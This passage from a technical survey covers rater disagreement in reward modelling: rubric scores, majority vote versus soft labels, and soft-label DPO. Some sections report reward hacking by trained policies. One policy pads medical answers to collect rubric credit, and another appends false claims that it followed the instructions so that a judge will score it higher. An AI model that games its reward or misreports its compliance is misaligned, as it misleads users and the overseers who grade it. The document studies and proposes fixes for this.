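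Here n_i is the number of people who rated criterion i. The fourth root gives a criterion with 16 raters twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same mean. CoVal-core instead uses the share of criteria met.

The mean rating hides disagreement. If 60% of participants rate a criterion at 8 and 40% rate it at −8, the mean is 1.6, the same as if everyone cared about it only slightly. With a 50/50 split, the mean is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score.

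To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. Each prompt had three responses: the original crowd favorite, a rewrite of it that added criteria from the rubric, and a rewrite aimed at general improvement. The team averaged the participants' rankings and checked how often the rubric ordered two responses the same way as the crowd. CoVal-full matched the crowd on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched individuals' choices less often, a little over 60% of the time.

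On the original responses, the figures were only 61% for the full version and 58% for the core version, even though the same participants had supplied the rubrics and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two tests aren't directly comparable because they used different responses. The lower figures may still be more relevant to contested items, because the team had written the original responses to represent different viewpoints, whereas all three responses in the later test were derived from one that the crowd already liked.

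Pruning had little effect on the ranking of the new responses, and the full and core rubrics ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. But it removed some of the main conflicts. In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full rubric rewards both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, while the core rubric includes neither. A reward based on the core rubric would therefore give no direct signal about whether to object, which is plausibly what the participants disagreed about most. The team notes that the core rubric often reflects the dominant views among participants. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that using the score as a training target could encourage long, checklist-style responses.

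### Whether detailed definitions raise agreement

Some conflicts arise because a provision is vague, and a longer definition might prevent them. Berlin and Swanda tested this for content moderation at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). They wrote a detailed document, called a constitution, for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines, with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples.

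Six AI models labeled real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the full document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and in 1.0 with the document. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6. The smallest was from 2.5 to 1.7, between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 on hate speech in the content of a conversation. Detailed definitions made these models agree more often, although they can still agree on a wrong label.

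The evidence for human raters is less encouraging. Three people and three AI models applied the full documents to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The people were not unanimous on non-violent criminal intent in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gaps were much smaller for harassment (4.3% for people and 3.8% for models) and hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%). Nobody labeled these conversations using the short definitions, so we can't tell whether the full documents helped people. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often chose one category when several applied, and that they flagged alarming language without following the decision rules.

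Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different but real provision, and a person could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. If a developer added a ruling on the pet question to the specification, raters would probably agree more often. But that would be a policy decision, and it wouldn't change what the raters think the model should do.

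### Offsetting a missed criterion with easy ones

Even a rubric that produces consistent grades can fail as a training reward. If p_i is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, the expected reward under a weighted sum is:

E[R] = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i

A given increase in p_i always adds the same amount to the reward, however difficult the criterion is and whatever else the response gets wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical answer in which a reminder to stay hydrated adds as much as a correct decision about emergency care, though the reminder is far easier to learn.

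The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An AI judge scored the model on two sets of criteria. The coverage score, based on detailed criteria for each case like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The appropriateness score, based on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the response shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in text.

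No clinicians graded these responses, but two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The researchers could detect the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their proposed repair sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it:

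R = Σ_k W_k × (Π_{i in k} q_i) / Σ_k W_k

Here q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and W_k is the total weight of group k. Failing any criterion removes all credit for its group, and the reward is a weighted sum across groups. If a policy makes the right emergency decision only 10% of the time, a hydration reminder in the same group can earn at most a tenth of the group's weight on average. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

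The researchers compared these repairs with several other changes to the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria with a holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
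| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping or holistic scoring recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights or shortening the responses recovered almost none. The differences among the last three rows are within the variation between training runs, so a simple holistic score did as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2. The weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks, so it isn't harmful everywhere.

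Stricter grouping can also leave the policy with less to learn from, because GRPO can't train the policy on a set of responses that all get the same reward. When the researchers put every criterion into one group, about two thirds of the sets had identical rewards.

All the repaired policies still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Missing criteria may explain part of the remaining loss. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics studied was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for correctness or avoiding something. After training with a strong AI judge on medical rubrics, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kinds of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.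 The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Judge errors add to the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. About a third of all false credits went to responses that contained only one part of a multi-part criterion. This is a particular concern for ProRubric, whose judge returns a single verdict on each group of criteria.

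A policy can also learn to persuade the judge. Liu and Wang trained one policy with a judge that only read the responses, and the policy began to end its answers with assurances that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 test responses, 56 explicitly claimed compliance, compared with 1 from the untrained model. The share of prompts on which the policy met every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Liu and Wang's own judge can run code to check requirements such as word counts. The policies trained with it made such claims in at most 2 responses and followed instructions better than the untrained model.

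There is less evidence for the veto and the ordered rule themselves. Yu and colleagues' full method raised average scores on image-and-text benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training with ordinary answer checking, but it also introduced detailed rubrics and a new judging process, so the veto's own contribution is unclear. Liu and Wang likewise tested the ordered rule together with a different rubric generator and judge.

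These experiments also use one verdict per criterion, so they don't show what happens when a panel disagrees about a hard rule. Suppose 60% of the rater pool thinks Response A satisfies the harm provision, and everyone agrees it meets the other three criteria. If a randomly chosen five-person panel decides each provision by majority vote before applying the veto, A gets the full reward of 1 about 68% of the time and 0 otherwise. Applying the veto to each rater's verdicts separately and averaging the results gives A an expected reward of 0.6, and a single rater can change the panel's average by only 0.2.

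## Taking the majority vote

The simplest way to use a 3–2 vote is to record A as the winner and discard the counts. A reward model trained on such labels learns how often a panel's majority would choose A, rather than that 60% of raters prefer A. The majority rate is higher than 60% and depends on the size of the panel.

### What the reward model learns

Suppose the dataset contains many pairs like the pet question, all with the same 60/40 split, and a new random panel of m raters votes on each one. If m is odd, the majority picks A with probability:

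M = Σ_{k > m/2} C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of m. With five raters and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so M is about 0.683. If the reward model gives these pairs a margin of d, its average loss on the majority labels is:

−M log sigmoid(d) − (1 − M) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

This is lowest when sigmoid(d) = M. The model therefore learns a margin of log(0.683 / 0.317), or about 0.77, but a margin of 0.41 would match the raters.

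The gap widens as the panel grows. The last column below gives the effect on the optimal policy with beta = 0.1, relative to the starting model.

| Raters per panel | Majority picks A | Learned margin | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | 450 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 | 2,100 |
| 9 | 73% | 1.01 | 25,000 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.71 | 25 million |

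With one rater per pair, the margin is calibrated because the "majority" is just one random rater's vote. A developer who pays for four more raters but keeps only the majority vote gets worse calibration. The 60/40 split is close to the average in the MultiPref pairs used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), where an average of 63% of raters chose the majority option. Taking the majority of five raters also exaggerates lopsided splits, turning 90% into 99.1% and raising the margin from 2.2 to 4.75.

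Panels with an even number of raters also need a rule for ties. With four raters and a 60/40 split, about 35% of panels tie. If a coin flip settles the ties, A wins 65% of the time, exactly as with three raters. If the developer drops the tied pairs, A wins 73% of the rest, so a panel of four produces more overconfidence than a panel of five.

All these figures are averages over many similar pairs. The learned margin settles at 0.77 only because about 32% of those pairs have a majority for B. A large model that memorizes individual labels can learn a much larger margin.

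### The theory of Cheng, Asi and Duchi

The most thorough analysis of this choice is by Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?* They study yes-or-no labels in general, but the model carries over easily to preference pairs. Describe each pair by a list of numbers x, such as the differences between the two responses in length, detail and harmfulness. All raters share one list of weights v, and each rater independently prefers A with probability:

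P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(v · x)

The product v · x is the reward margin. The direction of v determines which response wins, and its length determines the size of the margin. A model can therefore pick the right winner every time and still be badly overconfident, because its estimate of v has the right direction but is too long.

Cheng and colleagues compare two estimates of v from n items with m labels each, one from a logistic regression on all n × m labels and the other from the same regression on the n majority labels. As n grows, the first estimate converges to v, while the second converges to a vector with the same direction but the wrong length. For large panels, the ratio of that vector's length to v's is proportional to the square root of m. Going from 25 raters to 100 would therefore roughly double every margin, even if the raters' opinions stayed the same.

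Adding raters also improves the estimate of the direction more slowly with majority labels. The variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/m with all the labels, but in proportion to 1/√m with majority labels in the standard case, where x follows a normal distribution. Ignoring constants, 25 raters reduce the variance 25-fold with all the labels and only fivefold with majority labels. This is because a majority label carries information about v only when the vote could have gone either way. In a large panel, that happens only when the margin is within about 1/√m of zero, which is true of only about a 1/√m share of the items.

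The loss depends on how many items are close calls. When most are, a model learns the direction from majority labels nearly as fast as from the full set. When most items are easy, voting removes almost all the dissent, and a model can then separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression becomes unstable on such data and may have no finite solution.

A better training method can't fully repair this. The paper proves that no estimator restricted to majority labels can beat the 1/√m rate. It also proves that majority labels alone don't determine the length of v, because a different length would produce the same data if the panel size and the curve from margins to votes were also different. A developer who recorded the panel size and trusted the sigmoid could work backward from 68% to 60%, but this correction gets less precise as the panel grows.

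### The experiments

The theory predicts that models trained on all labels will be more accurate and better calibrated than models trained on majority labels. Cheng and colleagues tested this on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, each with 39 labels from crowdworkers. They trained both kinds of model on between 1 and 35 labels per image and repeated the experiment 100 times. To measure calibration, they compared the log-odds a model predicted for an image with the log-odds implied by the workers' votes, which is the same as comparing margins. Both models became more accurate with more workers, but the one trained on all labels was significantly more accurate and better calibrated.

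Their next dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels each. Workers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two methods did about equally well on the full set. When the researchers kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of workers agreed, training on all labels gave better results. So the choice of method matters mainly for contested items, and a developer who checks overall accuracy on a mostly easy dataset may see no difference.

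They also simulated labelers of adjustable skill for 60,000 images. Training on every label beat training on majority labels and two methods that estimate each labeler's reliability, including Dawid and Skene's. In this simulation, the trained model had exactly the same form as the model that generated the labels, which favors using all of them. In all three experiments, the images had a correct answer, and the models were simple classifiers on top of fixed image features. The results support the statistical argument, but they don't show how much a large reward model would gain on questions like the pet one.

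### When majority voting works well

Majority voting helps when dissenting votes are mistakes, through the same arithmetic that distorts the pet question. If five raters independently check the rule of one haiku per response, each with 90% accuracy, their majority will be correct 99.1% of the time. The developer wants the model to learn that three haikus definitely break the rule, not how often people miscount.

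Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when no other way of combining the votes could do better. Suppose every item has one true label, raters are equally reliable, and each errs independently at a rate e below 50%. Majority voting then recovers the true label as often as a method that knows the error rate and the frequency of each label, provided that:

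e < share of items with the first label < 1 − e

Preference pairs satisfy this easily because the choice of which response to call A is arbitrary, so A is the true winner about half the time. Compliance labels may not satisfy it. For example, if 5% of responses violate the specification and raters err 10% of the time, a 3–2 vote for "non-compliant" is right only about 32% of the time.

Majority voting is also more robust when the developer has the wrong model of how people vote, for example because some raters are more careful than others or because votes don't follow a sigmoid. Cheng and colleagues show that the direction estimated from all labels then stops getting more precise as the panel grows, because the mismatch doesn't average out. The majority-vote estimate keeps improving, though at its slower rate, as long as raters lean toward the same side of each item, however strongly or weakly.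 Its margins are still too large, so this robustness is a reason to trust its choice of winner but not its confidence. If the developer can estimate each rater's reliability well, training on all labels with those estimates restores the faster rate.

### Whether raters share one standard

Both the theory and this defense of majority voting assume that raters share the same standard and differ only in how noisily they apply it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the usual preference model also assumes this. The evidence is mostly against this assumption for rules that call for judgment.

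*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied a dataset in which three people labeled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label. The paper looked at posts where the raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who disagreed overlapped in their highlights about as much as raters who agreed. This suggests that the dissenters hadn't simply misread the post, since they would then probably have highlighted different words.

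This looks like a difference in thresholds, where people see the same evidence but apply different cutoffs. It violates the shared-standard model, which requires every rater to be undecided about the same items. A model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 on the posts near this boundary that it misclassified. A model with a separate output for each of 106 raters averaged 0.50, though it was also less accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues had three raters per post, so they can't rule out that some of the splits are noise.

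Larger panels make it easier to see why raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, and fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked safe responses as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others consistently applied their own interpretation, marking a response as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle either case. Better task instructions would remove the conflicts caused by misunderstanding, but the developer has to decide what the policy is to remove the others.

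Even when raters really are inconsistent, a developer can't assume that their errors will cancel out in a majority vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. Raters who were less consistent across similar prompts also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

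### A minority that never wins

Now suppose the 60/40 split on the pet question comes from two groups, one that reads the harm provision as allowing an answer and always votes for A, and another that reads it as forbidding an answer and always votes for B. If each pair gets a new random panel, the calculation from the start of this section doesn't change. The majority still picks A 68% of the time, and the labels look exactly as they would if everyone were a noisy voter with a 60% chance of choosing A.

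The two cases differ in how often each rater is outvoted. If everyone is equally noisy, each rater is on the winning side of a five-person panel about 70% of the time. With two groups, members of the larger one win 82% of the time and members of the smaller one 52%. The smaller group still wins about a third of the votes, because random panels sometimes contain three or more of its members. With 101 raters, that share falls to about 2%.

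With a fixed panel, the majority vote removes all information about the disagreement. If the same five people label every pair and three of them read the provision permissively, A wins every time. AI judges usually form a fixed panel, since a developer picks about three models and runs them on everything. If two of the three share a lenient reading, the strict judge's view never reaches the training data. The reward model then gets the same training signal from these pairs as from pairs on which all three agree, so its margin has no finite optimum.

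Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial example of this. Their data had two clusters on which all raters agreed and a third with a permanent 70/30 split, where the majority label was always the 70% choice. They trained a classifier on the majority labels, then adjusted its confidence with a standard correction fitted to the same kind of labels. The average calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against individual raters, with most of the error in the contested cluster. A developer who tested only on held-out majority labels would have concluded that the correction worked.

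Common quality checks can remove a minority even before the vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, points out that a project can raise its agreement statistics by removing dissenting raters. Removing half of the smaller group would turn the 60/40 split into 75/25, and a five-person majority would then pick A about 90% of the time.

Whether a developer should mind that some raters are outvoted depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. If the raters of the pet question stand in for the specification's writers, the writers can rule on the harm provision and overrule either group. If the raters represent the public, a rule under which 40% of them lose every time is much harder to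 defend. The rule is easier to accept if people who lose on one provision win on others, which the developer can check only with rater IDs.

Keeping the vote counts would preserve the size of the minority, but a single reward model still couldn't represent who belongs to it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a dataset about irony that records each rater's gender. A model that predicted the distribution of votes matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels. The gap between the groups stayed the same, because the model gives one distribution per comment and can't weight men's and women's judgments differently.

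## Training on the split itself with soft labels

A soft label records the panel's 3–2 split on the pet question as 0.6, and the reward model learns to predict that share. On average, the margin it learns matches the raters' split, whatever the panel's size.

### The loss and its minimum

Let m be the reward margin and p the share of raters who prefer A. The soft-label loss takes the usual loss for each possible winner and weights it by the share of raters who chose that winner:

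L(m) = −p log sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−m)

Its slope is simple:

dL/dm = sigmoid(m) − p

The slope is zero when the predicted probability, sigmoid(m), equals p, which happens at the margin m = log(p / (1 − p)). This margin is 0.41 for a 60/40 split and 2.2 for a 90/10 split. It is the only minimum because sigmoid(m) always rises with m. With a hard label for A, p is 1 and the slope is negative at every margin, so the loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum.

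In the table below, a negative slope means that training raises the margin, and a positive slope means that training lowers it.

| Current margin | Predicted probability of A | Slope with a hard label for A | Slope with a soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.68 | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.30 |

The loss on a 60/40 pair cannot fall below 0.67. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into the entropy of the raters' votes and the KL divergence between the votes and the prediction. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. A high loss on contested pairs therefore doesn't mean the reward model has failed to learn them.

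Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if the data always favor one response, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite margin, and the optimal policy never gives the other response, whatever the value of beta. They also note that this can happen by chance when there are only a few votes. With a true 80/20 split, about a third of five-person panels vote 5–0 for the majority side. Soft labels don't prevent this, because a 5–0 vote still gives a target of 1. In practice, reward models usually fall short of these extreme targets, which keeps the margins finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

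### Training on every rater's vote

A developer can get the same result without computing a share by entering the pet question in the dataset five times, with A as the winner in three entries and B in two. If the current margin is 0.77, the model gives A a probability of 0.683. Each vote for A then contributes a slope of −0.317, and each vote for B contributes +0.683. The five slopes add up to 0.415 and average 0.083, which is the soft-label slope in the table. The two methods always agree because the soft-label loss is the average of the losses on the individual votes.

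If the votes arrive in separate training steps, the slopes match only on average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for any number of classes and calculates the extra noise. For a preference pair, the variance of the slope is p(1 − p), so it is 0.24 for a 60/40 split and zero when everyone agrees.

They then tested whether the noise matters, using the CIFAR-10H images. In one method, the network trained on a different recorded vote for each image in each epoch (a full pass through the data). In another, it trained on votes drawn at random. With all the votes available, random votes did as well as soft labels. The average loss against the full set of votes was 0.505 for random votes, 0.510 for soft labels and 0.728 for majority labels.

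With only five votes per image, training on single random votes did slightly better than training on soft labels, with losses of 0.560 to 0.565 compared with 0.586. The gains tended to be larger on images where the available votes differed more from the full distribution, which suggests that the noise from using single votes kept the network from fitting the quirks of a small sample. Keeping the same random vote for 50 epochs raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the network had time to memorize it. The five-vote comparison used five training runs per setting, and all of these results come from image classification.

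Reward models also train for far fewer epochs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran 200, while Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran one or two in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. With so few epochs, using one vote per epoch would leave at least three of the five votes unused, so it is better to include all five copies, one per vote, or to train on the vote share.

A single random vote matches the true split on average, so a developer could also spread a fixed labeling budget over more pairs, with one vote on each. Li and colleagues got better results from the judges they trained on single labels and credit the greater variety of prompts, though the training methods differed too. With one vote per pair, the developer can't tell which pairs are contested and would need more votes to check the model's predictions on them.

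### Soft labels in DPO

The same loss works for DPO once we replace the reward margin with the one that the policy implies:

h = beta × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

Soft-label DPO loss = −p log sigmoid(h) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−h)

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls this conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO pushes the policy toward A with a strength proportional to 1 − sigmoid(h), which never reaches zero. The soft version replaces the 1 with p, so on the pet question the push stops when h reaches 0.41. That still allows the 58-fold rise in A's odds calculated in the first section.

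A 50/50 pair has a target of h = 0, so the policy should keep the starting model's odds between the two responses. If training on other pairs has made A more likely relative to B, this pair pulls the odds back toward where they started, which leaving it out would not do. The paper treats these updates as unnecessary because it takes a 50/50 label to mean that both responses are equally good. If raters are divided over a provision, a developer might want the policy to stay near the starting model's odds, though nobody chose those odds as the right answer.

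The paper also argues that a model can predict preferences accurately and still generate worse responses. In a toy problem with 100 possible responses, much of the training data came from a low-reward region. Soft-label DPO fitted the preferences well, but its policy's most likely response was in that region. Ordinary DPO moved the policy toward higher rewards. In experiments with labels from an AI judge, soft-label DPO also did poorly when most labels were only moderately confident. The paper proposes shrinking the update on close pairs instead.

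This objection is good when a label of 0.7 is a weak measurement of which response is better. It is weaker for the pet question, where a policy that gives the majority's answer more reliably isn't clearly an improvement.

### Smoothing the votes of a small panel

For a 60/40 split, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five raters and 28 with three. Three raters can't produce a share of 0.6, and 28% of three-rater panels would be unanimous. The table shows every possible result for five raters, with two ways of smoothing each one.

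| Votes for A and B | Chance with a 60/40 split | Raw label | Margin at the raw label | Smoothed toward 0.5 | Smoothed toward similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 8% | 1.0 | Infinite | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 4–1 | 26% | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 3–2 | 35% | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 2–3 | 23% | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1–4 | 8% | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0–5 | 1% | 0.0 | Minus infinity | 0.14 | 0.30 |

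The first method adds one imaginary vote to each side. If k of n raters prefer A, the label becomes:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Smoothing makes every target finite and reduces the typical error on the pet question from 22 points to 16, but it also biases the labels toward 0.5. Across many 60/40 pairs, the average smoothed label is 0.57, so the reward model would learn a margin of 0.29 instead of 0.41. The bias is worse on clear cases. If 99% of raters agree that a response breaks the one-haiku rule, the raw share from five raters is typically off by 4 points and the smoothed share by 14.

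The second method moves the label toward the average for similar pairs:

(k + s × p_0) / (n + s)

Here p_0 is the average share for similar pairs, and s is the number of imaginary votes given to that average. A reasonable choice is s = p_0(1 − p_0) / v − 1, where v is the variance of the true splits among those pairs. The table assumes a p_0 of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the true splits, which gives s = 5. The typical error on the pet question falls to 11 points, partly because its true split equals the average. For haiku pairs, p_0 would be close to 1, so smoothing would do little harm.

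An average over similar pairs has to use a share defined by what the responses do, such as the share of raters who prefer the response that answers over the one that declines. The names A and B are arbitrary, so if the developer assigned them at random, the average share preferring A would be 0.5 for every kind of pair.

A reward model that doesn't memorize individual pairs already does much of this smoothing. The raw shares from many 60/40 pairs average 0.6, so the noise cancels when the model gives all those pairs about the same margin. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves a version of this for squared error. The noise from small panels adds the same constant to every model's expected error, so it doesn't change which model is best. Explicit smoothing is most useful when the model trains long enough to fit each panel separately, or when unanimous panels are common.

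Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, works less well than training on the raters' actual votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested it as a baseline. It reached a loss of 0.626, improving on majority labels by a little under half as much as soft labels did. But it made the network's uncertainty a worse predictor of which images people disagreed on. The rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and the raters' was 0.21, compared with 0.29 for majority labels and 0.39 for soft labels.

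### Soft labels from AI judges

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI judge. The developer can average repeated verdicts, ask the judge for a number, or read the probabilities the judge assigns to each answer's tokens. All three depend on the judge's uncertainty resembling the raters' disagreement, and in Li and colleagues' tests, repeated verdicts predicted the raters' split poorly.

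Among sources of soft labels, token probabilities have the longest history. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) used them to train Anthropic's models to be harmless. A judge model received a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The judge's relative probabilities for the two responses were the training target. Drawing one principle per pair resembles drawing one random rater per pair, so over many similar pairs the reward model learns something like an average over the principles.

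These soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, which the team suspected was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The probabilities became far too confident when the judge reasoned step by step before answering, because its reasoning usually included its choice, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1. The team therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

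A cap of 0.6 limits the target margin to 0.41 on every pair. This happens to be the right margin for the pet question, but a pair on which every rater agreed would get the same label. Judge probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 both become 0.6, so clamping controls overconfidence by discarding most of the information about which pairs are contested. Bai and colleagues describe these comparisons as qualitative, and they used 2022 models, but newer judges are likely to be overconfident too when their token probabilities are read after they have reasoned to a verdict.

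### Comparisons with majority labels

Fang and colleagues ran the most direct test on reward models. They trained Llama models of three sizes on four preference datasets, using either vote shares or majority labels. Human raters labeled MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and ten other reward models labeled PersonalLLM. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each response and dropped pairs that split exactly 50/50.

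They tested on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Each cell in the table gives the soft-label result first and the majority-label result second.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P Brier score |
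|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 0.264 / 0.310 | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 0.204 / 0.198 | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 0.222 / 0.252 | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 0.239 / 0.270 | 0.262 / 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 0.203 / 0.244 | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 0.130 / 0.141 | 0.248 / 0.235 |

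Soft labels gave a better Brier score than majority labels in nine of the twelve comparisons, but their effect on accuracy was inconsistent. The exceptions on Brier score include comparisons involving HelpSteer2 and the 3B model trained on MultiPref. For that model, majority labels gave a slightly better Brier score and higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%).

The benchmarks treat one response in each pair as the winner, so they can't show whether a model predicts 60% when 60% of raters agree. Several scores are also near or above 0.25, and a model can improve such a score just by becoming less confident about everything. Fang and colleagues confirm that soft labels produced smaller margins. Scaling down all of a majority-label model's margins might close part of the gap.

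The difference also affected the trained policy. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a 1B policy, then scored its responses with a separate 13B reward model. With majority labels, the policy's scores soon began to fall as it exploited errors in its reward model, while the soft-label policy's scores held up better. The two kinds of reward model did about equally well, however, at choosing the best of several finished responses. Smaller margins have the same effect as a stronger penalty (a larger beta), so raising beta might have protected the majority-label policy too.

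Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets and used KL divergence to measure how closely the predictions matched the full set of votes. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 13% on judgments about whether one sentence implies another, 16% on ratings of politeness and 32% on ambiguous images. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the three results average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and was about the same on the other two. Politeness ratings are the most similar of the three to compliance labels, and that dataset has fewer than seven raters per item, so the benefit doesn't seem to require very large panels.

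Soft labels don't necessarily teach a model where people disagree. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found something similar for sexism in Arabic comments, where models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random contested comment above a random unanimous one, was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a simple word-frequency baseline's. Asking language models to predict the vote count didn't solve the problem either.

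### What a margin near zero can mean

Suppose two refusals of the pet question differ by one adjective, and every rater marks a tie. Suppose also that raters of another pair split evenly between those who insist on an answer and those who insist on a refusal. Both pairs get a soft label of 0.5 and a target margin of 0. Fang and colleagues' rules would remove both from the training data.

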